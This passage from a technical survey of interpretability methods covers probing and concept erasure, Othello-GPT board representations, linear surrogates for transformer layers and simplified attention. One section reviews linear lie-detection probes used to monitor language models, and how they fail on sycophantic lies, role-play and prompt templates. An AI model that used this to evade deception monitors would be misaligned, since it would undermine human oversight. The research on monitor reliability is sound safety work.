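Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that using a probe to remove a property also damages other properties. Their proof concerns a probe that could reach 100% accuracy using only the property's own features. If other features predict the property for the hardest examples, the probe will use them too, because this separates the two classes by a wider margin. The direction it learns therefore partly reflects those other features.

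Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for profession and one for gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first without using the second. A gender probe reads the direction (0.6, 0.8), which mixes the two coordinates. For the activation (1, 2), the dot product with this direction is 2.2, so removing the direction subtracts (1.32, 1.76) and leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The first coordinate has changed sign, so the classifier now predicts the wrong profession. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on gender.

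Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem with classifiers they had trained not to use the property being removed. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words. Whenever contradictions and negation words were correlated in the data used for removal, repeated removal reduced the classifier to guessing. A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a property, while the absence of a drop is better evidence that it doesn't. Even then, the method removes only what linear probes can find.

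Newer methods erase a property while removing less unrelated information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original procedure with two replacements. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the network's performance more than the original procedure did, so those results gave no evidence that the network used the property. Removing random directions never did more harm than the replacements did. The replacements still can't fully separate properties that occur together in the data, because removing everything linearly associated with one also removes part of the other.

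### Othello: a probe that passed the test

The best case for probing comes from Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "D3, E3", with no rules or description of the board.

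The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, still had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best MLP probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. This comparison rules out the possibility that the probe was computing the board from the moves by itself. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong.

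To find out whether the network used its representation of the board, they edited that representation. They took a partial game, chose one square, and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe reported a different disc there. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers bring in unedited information from earlier moves. The rules of Othello determine which moves should become legal or illegal after the edit. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's N most probable moves, and counted both the legal moves it left out and the illegal moves it included.

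The edit reduced the network's average number of prediction mistakes, measured against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are far from anything in the training data, and each edit required a different set of moves, so a probe that had merely found something correlated with the board would be unlikely to pass this test.

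Li and colleagues were right that the network contained and used a representation of the board, but they wrongly concluded from the failure of linear probes that this representation was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", meaning the player about to move and the opponent. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white.

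Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The product s·p is then +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. An MLP probe can compute this product from s and p, but no weighted sum of them can reproduce it. The first MLP probes had therefore converted the network's own encoding, player versus opponent, into the researchers' labels, black versus white.

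Knowing the encoding made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the "mine" direction to the residual stream, which left an average of 0.10 mistakes. They erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 mistakes to 0.02.

Later work supports the change of labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with a floor, the accuracy possible from knowing where players placed their discs but not which discs were later flipped. A linear probe for black and white scored 0.745, below the floor. One for mine and yours scored 0.986, 92% of the way from the floor to a perfect score. *MetaOthello* (2026) finds that linear probes for mine and yours also work on networks trained on several variants of the game at once, though less well than on networks trained on only one. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear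 Directions* (2026) argues that even separate linear probes for each square miss some of the structure, since squares and colours are distinct concepts.

Even here the probe doesn't provide the whole mechanism. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network works out the board before it finds the legal moves, by finding the first layer at which each was correct. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes correct before the board was, and this became more common towards the end. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the moves, reducing the average number of mistakes from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding moves, and that some need only part of the board.

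### Truth and deception probes on new kinds of input

Developers would like to use probes to monitor language models for lies. Researchers usually collect activations while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, then train a linear probe to separate the two. There is no equivalent of the Othello rules to determine what an edit should do, so they mostly test these probes on new kinds of deception.

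*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports such tests on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes scored an AUC above 0.95 in every domain when tested on data like their training data. Probes trained on any of five types of factual truth also worked on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and lies in a setting that inverted the usual expectations about honesty. A probe trained on the inverted setting scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths and falsehoods. Guessing would score 0.5, so the probe's output was related to truth but often ranked falsehoods above truths.

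A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, which suggests that some directions track truth across all the domains. But because the training data covered every domain tested, this result doesn't establish that the probe would catch a type of lie missing from that data. The geometry also depends on how developers train the model. Probes transferred between sycophancy and ordinary truth substantially better in base models than in the chat models made from them.

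Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that no single probe was best for all types of deception. One universal probe improved AUC by 0.032, and matching a probe to each type improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because they chose the matches after seeing the results. The pair of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. They therefore recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and train probes for those.

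The instructions matter so much partly because a probe can use them to tell lies from honest answers. *Rift* (2026) trains a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tests it on others, such as science and history. Every lie came from a prompt that began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Testing on other subjects wouldn't reveal this, because the template stayed the same. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) varies the role-play itself, testing eight published linear probes on models that play characters with false beliefs. It finds failures under role-play and reliance on spurious correlations.

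A probe can fail on new data even when the activations still contain the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) attributes some failures to aliasing, where truth coincides with something else throughout the training data and the probe can learn either one. In its experiments, truth was still perfectly recoverable from the same activations at the same position. Failed transfer is therefore much stronger evidence against the particular probe than evidence that the model no longer represents truth.

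### Neurons that detect word pairs but respond to something else

A probe can also read a few neurons or sparse autoencoder features instead of a whole layer. A neuron that can detect a concept on its own may seem to represent it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this with 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security". For each pair, they trained probes to separate text containing the pair from text containing only one of the two words.

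The reported mean AUC for neurons is 0.988. In the layer-by-layer results for Gemma 3 4B, the single best neuron scores 0.85 to 0.89 and eight neurons together score 0.98 to 0.99, so it isn't clear that single neurons reach 0.988. Either way, the neurons are good detectors by this measure.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then searched ordinary web text for the passage that activated each chosen neuron most strongly. That passage contained the right word pair in almost none of the 1,500 cases, compared with 75.6% for features of a transcoder, a sparse model trained to imitate an MLP layer.

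The two results are compatible because AUC depends only on the examples in the test. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 for "social security", 1 for either word without the other, and 9 for dates. If the test contains no dates, the neuron separates the examples perfectly, giving an AUC of 1, but its strongest activations in ordinary text are all on dates. A researcher who saw only the AUC would call it a "social security" neuron.

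## Linear maps in place of transformer layers

A probe predicts one property from a layer's activations. A linear map can also replace the layer, predicting its full output vector from its input vector. Even if the network still works after the replacement, the original layer may do much more than multiply by a matrix.

The procedure is:

1. Run the network on ordinary text and record the layer's input x and output y at each token position.
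2. Find the matrix W and the constant vector b that minimise the average of ‖y − (Wx + b)‖².
3. Compute R² on text left out of the fit.
4. Splice the map into the network and measure the change in perplexity.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 40 is about as uncertain as one choosing among 40 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

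Step 2 has an exact solution, and using gradient descent instead can make a nearly linear layer look strongly nonlinear. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted one MLP layer of GPT-2 both ways. The exact map had an R² of 0.95, while a map trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps reached only about 0.25.

### A score of 0.99 from copying the input

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the residual stream before and after each layer in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. Their linearity score, the R² of the best linear map from one to the other, was about 0.99. But a transformer layer adds its result to the stream, so most of the stream passes through unchanged. When they scored only what each layer added, linearity fell significantly. They attribute the high scores partly to the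 small size of these additions.

A calculation with single numbers shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a layer receives x with variance 1 and adds an update u with mean 0 and variance 0.01, uncorrelated with x. The output x + u then has variance 1.01. A surrogate that just copies x is wrong by exactly u, so

R² on the output = 1 − 0.01/1.01 = 0.990

Copying the input amounts to predicting an update of zero, so

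R² on the update = 1 − 0.01/0.01 = 0

The update can be uncorrelated with x even when x fully determines it. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the update 0.1·(x² − 1)/√2 meets all the conditions above, and so does a suitably shifted and scaled |x|. These two updates are different computations with no linear part, yet both layers get a linearity score of 0.990.

More generally, the best linear map for the output is the best map for the update plus a copy of the input, so both make the same errors. This gives

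1 − R²(output) = (1 − R²(update)) · variance of update / variance of output

If the update has 1% of the output's variance, the linearity score can't fall below 0.99, whatever the layer does.

Scoring the update removes this floor. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, did this for whole transformer blocks (attention and MLP together) and found that R² in Mistral 7B rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.93 in the last. In GPT-2 it was about 0.95 at every depth. Whipp's scores for GPT-2's MLP layers alone range from 0.22 to 0.996. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of the score. Salfati's formula doesn't subtract the average update, so it counts a large constant addition as variation the map has explained.

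### Close fits that wreck the predictions

Whipp fitted an exact linear map to every MLP layer of three small language models, scored it on the layer's own output, and then spliced it into the network. Some of the results are:

| MLP layer | R² | Perplexity added |
|---|---|---|
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, layer 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
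| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

The original perplexity was about 41 for llama-160m and 64 for GPT-2. Replacing layer 0 with a linear map nearly tripled llama's perplexity but raised GPT-2's by 4%, even though the GPT-2 map left five times as large a share of the variance unexplained.

One reason is that a single direction can dominate R², as with the massive activations described earlier. The map for GPT-2's layer 2 has an R² of 0.996 overall but only 0.16 for the median coordinate of the output vector. This can't be the whole explanation, because a linear map fits most coordinates of Pythia's layer 0 well, with a median R² of 0.89, and replacing that layer still added 52 points.

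The other reason is that later layers may depend on directions with little variance, so the direction of an error matters as well as its size, as in the earlier example with h1 and h2. Salfati tested this in GPT-2 by keeping only the highest-variance directions of the residual stream in the middle blocks. Eight directions held about 95% of the variance, but keeping only those raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, which held 99.9% of the variance, still raised perplexity to 145.

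Whipp also added a small number of products of input values to each linear map. For llama's layer 0, this raised R² by only 0.002 but cut the added perplexity from 76 to 43, so over two-fifths of the increase had come from an error that barely affects R².

Replacing a layer with a poorly fitting map can also harm a model's performance only modestly. In two MLP layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, linear maps explained only 4% to 7% of the variance. The simple replacements Whipp tried in those layers raised perplexity by 2.9 to 5.1 points from 19.8.

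Approximation error is still informative for comparing cases within a model. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, fitted a separate map around each of many token representations and compared each map's error with the KL divergence the map caused in the output. The average rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. For linear maps, the correlation was also much weaker among the worst-fitted cases (0.06) than among the best-fitted ones (0.80). So the error can help find where a surrogate is likely to fail, but the splice-in test is still necessary.

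### Layers that become linear at little cost

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) reports much more favourable results for GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. Replacing any one MLP from layer 2 to layer 15 with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.6% to 2.5%. Replacing the last layer's MLP raised it by 12.3%, and replacing the first layer's was catastrophic. In GPT-2 Large, no single replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. Results for the Pythia models were less favourable. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version, replacing the MLP in layer 10 raised perplexity by 1.9%, but replacing the one in layer 0 raised it by 513%.

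These results support a claim about prediction. On text like Wikipedia, GPT-2 Medium predicts almost as well when a linear map replaces one of its middle MLPs and the rest of the network is unchanged. That may be enough for someone who wants to reduce the compute needed to run the model.

The perplexity results don't establish that the MLP computes a linear function, because perplexity averages over tokens. At layer 12, the linear map raised the loss by only 0.003 on the median token, but by at least 0.45 on one token in twenty. On those tokens, the model gave the correct continuation at most 64% of its former probability. Balogh tried to list the tokens that need the nonlinear computation, but the list failed on other Wikipedia articles, where the effects had a correlation of only 0.04 with the original ones. The same word needed the nonlinear computation in some contexts but not in others.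 A researcher who took the layer to be linear would miss what it does in the contexts where that computation is needed.

If replacing a layer with a linear map barely hurts performance, it may also be because the network hardly needs the layer. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that they could remove some of the most linear layers without much loss in performance. To distinguish a nearly linear layer from a dispensable one, a researcher has to compare using the linear map with deleting the layer or replacing its output with the average.

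Errors also grow quickly when several layers are made linear together. Balogh replaced layers 4 to 15 at once. Replacing any one of them alone had raised perplexity by at most 2.5%, so twelve independent replacements would have raised it by at most 34%, but the actual rise was 246%. Salfati found the same problem when replacing whole blocks one after another. Over five blocks, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151 points. The errors add up in the residual stream, and each replacement also changes the inputs to later blocks, so a block that was linear on the original network's inputs may not be linear on the new ones.

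The same holds for the choice of text. Balogh fitted linear maps for layers 10 to 13 on Wikipedia articles and replaced all four MLPs with them. Perplexity rose by 17.9% on other Wikipedia text and by 36.7% on LAMBADA, a set of passages from fiction. Whipp's R² scores barely changed between Wikipedia, *Moby-Dick* and a book of puzzles, but Whipp fitted new maps for each. This shows that the same layers are easy to fit on all three kinds of text, but it doesn't test whether a map fitted on one will work on another.

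Balogh then fine-tuned the network with the four linear layers in place, and perplexity on Wikipedia fell to 10.2% below the original. Balogh concludes that the MLPs at these layers had been harmful. The control experiment weakens this conclusion, because with equal training the unmodified network improved by 14.8% and the linear version by only 13.5%. A version that could mix each linear map with the original MLP did best, at 17.3%, so using less nonlinearity may help somewhat. But fine-tuning also changes the other layers, so the results describe a new network that has learned to work with linear layers.

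### An exact linear system for a single input

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reproduces the output of an entire language model on a given prompt using linear maps, one matrix per input token. Each matrix converts its token's starting vector into a contribution to the model's final vector. The contributions add up to the true output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the computer's rounding error. The method worked on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

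It relies on the fact that most nonlinear operations in these models multiply the input by a factor that depends on the input. Attention mixes vectors using weights computed from those same vectors. Normalisation divides a vector by its own size, and a gated activation multiplies a number by a gate. All of these have the form A(x)·x. Golden runs the model on the prompt and freezes every A(x) at the value it took, which makes the resulting map linear in x.

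The function x² can be treated the same way by writing it as x·x. Freezing one factor at x = 3 leaves the linear function 3x, which correctly gives 9 at x = 3 but gives 9.3 at x = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61. The derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, because it includes the effect of x on both factors. Multiplying this derivative by the input gives 18 instead of 9, but the tangent line 9 + 6(x − 3) gives 9.6 at x = 3.1, which is nearly right.

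The same difference separates Golden's matrix, the "detached Jacobian", from the true Jacobian. The detached Jacobian reproduces the output at one point but leaves out how a change in the input would alter the gates, attention weights and normalisation. The true Jacobian includes these effects and describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. Multiplying it by the input gives a result far from the output of these models.

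A linear map can easily be exact at a single point. A d × d matrix has d² entries, and requiring it to send one vector x to one vector y places only d conditions on them. The matrix y·xᵀ/‖x‖², for example, sends x to y exactly, whatever process produced y. An error of 10⁻¹³ therefore confirms that the algebra and the code are right, but it is no evidence about any other input. Golden acknowledges that the matrix is accurate only for the prompt it came from and would be very different a short distance away. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, because real prompts contain only vectors from a fixed vocabulary and never the points between them. But changing one word of a prompt gives another real prompt, which requires a new set of matrices.

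Unlike y·xᵀ/‖x‖², Golden's matrices come from the network's own weights, so they describe how each token contributed to the output once the gates and attention weights were set. They leave out how the network set those values, which is a large part of its mechanism.

Golden also reports a pilot test of whether the matrices carry meaning. Mixing a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" into an intermediate layer made Qwen 3 8B continue "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrix captures the concept. But the matrices have very low rank, so they send most inputs towards the same few output directions. The matrix might therefore push almost any prompt towards "Bridge", and the test doesn't show that the model normally handles the concept this way.

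### One linear map for each kind of fact

Requiring a linear map to work for many inputs tests it more strictly. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for maps that take a language model from a subject to a fact about it, such as from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". They studied 47 relations, including the instrument a person plays and the capital of a country, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

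Let s be the activation at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o the final activation from which the model predicts the answer. For eight examples of a relation, Hernandez and colleagues computed the true Jacobian of o with respect to s. They averaged the results to get a matrix W and a constant b, and approximated the model by

o ≈ β·W·s + b

They call this a linear relational embedding. The factor β, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J, is necessary because W underestimates how much o changes from one subject to another. In the four relations where they report this error, the true change was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as W predicted. The slope at each subject is therefore much shallower than the slope between subjects, which is a sign that the model's computation isn't linear over the whole range.

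They tested the maps in two ways:

- **Faithfulness** is how often the map and the model have the same top prediction for a new subject. This is the weaker sense of the word, agreement on outputs.
- **Causality** is how often an edit based on the map changes the model's answer as intended. To turn "trumpet" into "guitar", they inverted the map to find the necessary change in s, made that change, and let the rest of the model run.

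Across the relations, faithfulness averaged 0.59 and causality 0.81. For capitals, the scores were about 0.85 and 0.94. For company CEOs, no linear method scored above 0.06 on faithfulness, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues infer that the model finds these names by a nonlinear process.

The causality test shows that the model uses the information the map found in s. But an edit can succeed even where the map predicts poorly, because it only has to move s far enough in a suitable direction for the model's own nonlinear layers to produce the new answer. The edits are therefore good evidence that certain directions in s control the answer, but weaker evidence that the layers in between multiply by W. The two scores were strongly correlated across relations (0.84), but Hernandez and colleagues had chosen β to make them agree as well as possible,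 so the correlation overstates how much each score supports the other.

Failed fits are also hard to interpret. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) finds that linear maps can predict the answer's output embedding, the vector the model uses to score that token, where Hernandez and colleagues had found no linear encoding. It uses more examples per relation and a training objective based on the angle between vectors, so the earlier failure was due at least partly to the fitting method, as with Whipp's half-trained map.

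Even a successful map may not represent the relation it was fitted on. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) trained a map for each relation and applied it to the subjects of all the others. Some maps gave the right answer for another relation more than 70% of the time. Maps for the country of a city and the country of a dish, for example, both extracted a general "country of" property. A map for the first letter of a word also worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

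Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, offer a different explanation for why some relations are easier than others. They suggest that a linear map works when the answer is already prominent in the model's representation of the subject, before the relation appears in the prompt. To test this, they built an "entity lens", which uses Jacobians computed on the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for" to rank tokens by how strongly the model associates them with the subject. Although the lens uses no information about the relation, its ranking of the model's answer predicted the faithfulness of the linear maps across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

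This is a correlation, and it was weaker in six other models, including GPT-J (0.43). The lens also does badly when there are very few possible answers. A map for the gender of a name can do well by choosing between two words, even though no name is mainly known for its gender.

Rohweder and colleagues also combined parts of different maps. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they paired the constant from the "capital" map with the matrix from the "largest city" map. The hybrid gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the intact "capital" map, while the constant alone gave none. For athletes, the matrices for sport and playing position were similarly interchangeable. In the pairs they tested, the constant therefore determined which attribute the map returned, and the matrix supplied information about the subject that worked for either attribute. It would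 be wrong to read the matrix W as the model's procedure for finding capitals, even though the map predicts most capitals correctly and its edits nearly always work.

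## Simplified attention tested on new kinds of input

A surrogate's failure on unfamiliar inputs means little if the network also behaves erratically there. The failure is informative when the network still answers correctly, because a surrogate that works by the same steps should then do so too. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, created such a case by simplifying attention in small transformers.

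At each position, an attention head computes a vector called a query and takes its dot product with another vector, called a key, from every position so far. These dot products are called scores. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, which gives attention weights that add up to 1.

### A network that matches brackets

The first task was to predict the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. After `{ [ ] ( )`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `}`. A two-layer transformer can solve this with a method that earlier researchers wrote out by hand:

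1. The first layer counts opening brackets minus closing brackets, which gives the depth at each position. In the example, the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1.
2. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Here that is `{`, the bracket still waiting for its partner.

Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer and 32-dimensional keys and queries, on 200,000 strings. When they plotted the second layer's keys and queries along their main directions, the points were arranged by depth, much as the handwritten method would suggest. A researcher could easily report the mechanism from this plot without testing further.

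They instead built three simplified versions of the second layer's attention and ran the rest of the network as usual:

- **Projection** keeps only the few directions along which keys and queries vary most in 1,000 training strings.
- **Clustering** sorts the keys and queries from those strings into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- **One-token attention** gives all the weight to the highest-scoring key. It needs no fitting data.

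Some test strings had a familiar pattern of opening and closing brackets but different bracket types, some had new patterns, and some were nested more than 10 levels deep. The scores cover only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets, so the network couldn't do well by looking at just the last few symbols.

| Test strings | Network's accuracy | Projection onto four dimensions | One-token attention |
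|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 100% | Nearly 100% identical predictions | Close match |
| New patterns | Nearly 100% | Considerably less agreement | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Less agreement | Slightly more accurate than the network |

The row for new patterns is the clearest evidence against relying on in-distribution fit. The network handled these strings almost perfectly, but a surrogate that had seemed to match it perfectly often gave different answers. Clustering had the same problem. The familiar strings were all short, but the gap also appeared on new patterns of similar length, so length alone can't explain it.

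When the simplified versions made errors on new patterns, they tended to attend to a position an even number of steps away from the right one. An even number of symbols always lies between a bracket and its partner, and whether the depth is odd or even is one of the most prominent features of the keys and queries. The errors suggest that the simplified versions kept this coarse feature but blurred the difference between, say, depth 3 and depth 5.

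At ordinary depths, an eight-dimensional projection even reproduced some of the network's mistakes, in which it attended to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. But the projection failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the network succeeded. The second layer may well match brackets by depth, but the experiment rules out the more specific claim that it needs only four dimensions to do so.

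### A surrogate that does better than the network

One-token attention erred in the other direction, overestimating how well the network handles deep nesting. It was slightly more accurate than the network on the deeper strings and matched it on everything else.

The improvement came mostly at greater depths, in cases where the network's highest-scoring key was the right one but other keys also received too much weight. Giving all the weight to the top key removes the influence of the others.

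Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that something like this has to happen as inputs grow. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, the largest weight any one of n keys can receive is

e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

They found that δ averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a language model, on a file of about 4,000 tokens. With that spread, one key can receive up to 95% of the weight among 16 keys, but at most 7% among 4,000. The theorem is about length, and Friedman and colleagues varied depth, so it can explain at most part of their result. They also found that the network's keys were less clearly separated at new depths, which would spread the weight across more keys even in a short string.

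One-token attention doesn't always improve results. Veličković and colleagues point out that it makes them worse when the wrong key has the highest score, because the right key then gets no weight.

### Java and other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character of code. The training data were about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. They projected the keys and queries of one head at a time and, among the characters the network had originally predicted correctly, counted how often its prediction stayed the same.

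Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was larger for closing brackets and names that had already appeared in the function and smaller for spaces and standard keywords, which depend more on nearby characters.

One head that stood out appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps copy what came next. Cutting its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This is weaker evidence than the bracket result, because the fit in Java was already poor enough to make a careful researcher cautious. It suggests that the discarded dimensions matter more for copying in unfamiliar languages, so a researcher relying on the simplified head would underestimate how well the network's copying carries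 over.

Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other context helps predict the bracket type, so the network often doesn't need to match brackets precisely. They also found mixed results on a third task, translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into lists of commands. There was no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, but there was a small one when the sequences were longer than in training. Whether a surrogate carries over therefore depends on how the inputs change, and passing one test is limited evidence that it will pass another.

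### Why a close fit can discard something important

Friedman and colleagues propose two causes. The projection may leave out directions that hardly vary in the fitting data, or it may leave out directions that vary only a little but matter a great deal to the computation. A head with two-dimensional keys can show both. Let the keys for opening brackets be:

- (−3, −0.5) at depth 1
- (3, 0) at depth 2
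- (−3, 0.5) at depth 3

The first coordinate indicates only whether the depth is odd or even. The query at depth 1 is (−1, −4), which gives the three keys scores of 5, −3 and 1. The depth-1 bracket, which is the correct one, therefore gets 98% of the weight.

If we fit a projection onto one direction using data that stop at depth 2, there are only two different keys, and the line through them explains all the variance (R² = 1). The surrogate fails on strings that reach depth 3 because the projection moves the depth-3 key almost on top of the depth-1 key, so the head splits its weight nearly equally between them.

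Adding depth 3 to the fitting data doesn't help. When the three depths are equally common, the first coordinate holds 98% of the variance, so the projection keeps it and drops the second, which makes the keys for depths 1 and 3 identical. Keeping a second direction would solve the problem, but a researcher who sees an R² of 0.98 has little reason to add one.

Real networks give some features much less variance than others that matter equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output two properties of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new lists. Yet *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025),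 reports that the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the two main directions showed two clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one.

Part of the difference came from the order of learning. Training a network on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part arose because a network can compute a complicated property in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions.

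Low-variance features could plausibly have caused the failures on brackets and code, since the features needed for unusual inputs are often rare or complicated, but these experiments don't establish this. The mismatch between variance and importance that Salfati found in GPT-2 also appears in Mistral 7B, where the 128 highest-variance directions in a middle block overlap by only 4% with the 128 that best predict the output of the last block.

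### Fitting on broader data

If the fitting data are the problem, a possible remedy is to include more kinds of input. Friedman and colleagues thought that doing this, for instance by adding deeper strings before clustering, might reduce the gap in some cases, but they didn't test it.

Engineers have since tested much the same operation on larger models to save memory. A language model stores the keys of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store becomes very large for long texts. Projecting the keys onto a few directions makes it smaller. This use doesn't require a claim about the model's mechanism, but the projection's errors on new text still measure how well the fit generalizes.

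Some of the evidence is encouraging. In *Loki*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) fitted projections on encyclopedia articles, web text and books, and found that performance hardly depended on which they used. But all three were English prose, and their method uses the projection only to choose which tokens to attend to, then computes exact attention for those. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a single projection works across requests if the fitting data are diverse, but its method doesn't compress the first few tokens or the most recent ones.

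Larger changes in the text increase the error more. In *OjaKV*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fitted a projection on Wikipedia text and measured the squared error as a share of the vectors' squared length. The error was 0.035 on the fitting data and 0.255 on news articles. Updating the projection on a short stretch of the news articles reduced the error to 0.097, still nearly three times the error on the fitting data.

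*SAKI-RoPE* (Zhang, 2026) separates the effect of the data from the effect of choosing directions by variance. The error in an attention score is q·(k − k̂), where q is the query, k the key and k̂ its compressed version. An ordinary projection minimises the average of ‖k − k̂‖², which ignores the queries. Zhang derives the compression that minimises the average squared error in the score, so it keeps a low-variance direction if the queries have large enough components along it.

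The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with keys cut from 128 dimensions to 32, tested on non-fiction. The figures are the share of the 64 most-attended positions that the compressed keys also pick out, for the median head:

| Fitted on | Directions chosen by variance | Directions chosen by effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction | 0.762 | 0.810 |
| Literature | 0.710 | 0.759 |
| Python code | 0.670 | 0.725 |

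Choosing directions by their effect on scores improves results by about 0.05 in every row, and fitting on the wrong kind of text hurts both methods about equally. Broader data and a better criterion therefore address different problems, so neither replaces the other.

Fitting a surrogate on more data can make it worse. Many attention heads put a large weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is, and that token's key is unlike the others. Zhang fitted the ordinary projection on the first 512 tokens of a long text and used it to select 128 tokens for each head to attend to. The model's perplexity was 10.7, but it rose to 29.6 with 4,096 fitting tokens and to 35.2 with 16,384. In a larger sample, one unusual key contributes less to the total variance, so the projection no longer preserves it. Losing one token out of 128 hardly changes the average score for token selection. When Zhang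 forced the selection to include the first four tokens, perplexity stayed between 10 and 11 with either 512 or 4,096 fitting tokens.

These fitting samples all came from one text, so they differed only in size. But adding text on other subjects would presumably dilute a rare key in the same way. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed giving rare samples extra weight when fitting sparse dictionaries. That addresses the dilution more directly than adding data does.

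It can also be hard to know in advance which data to add. *TraceKV* (2026) compresses models that reason about images, and finds lower errors when it fits on reasoning the model wrote itself than when it fits on the questions with correct solutions attached. The model's own text evidently differed enough from correct solutions to affect the errors.

### What larger models leave open

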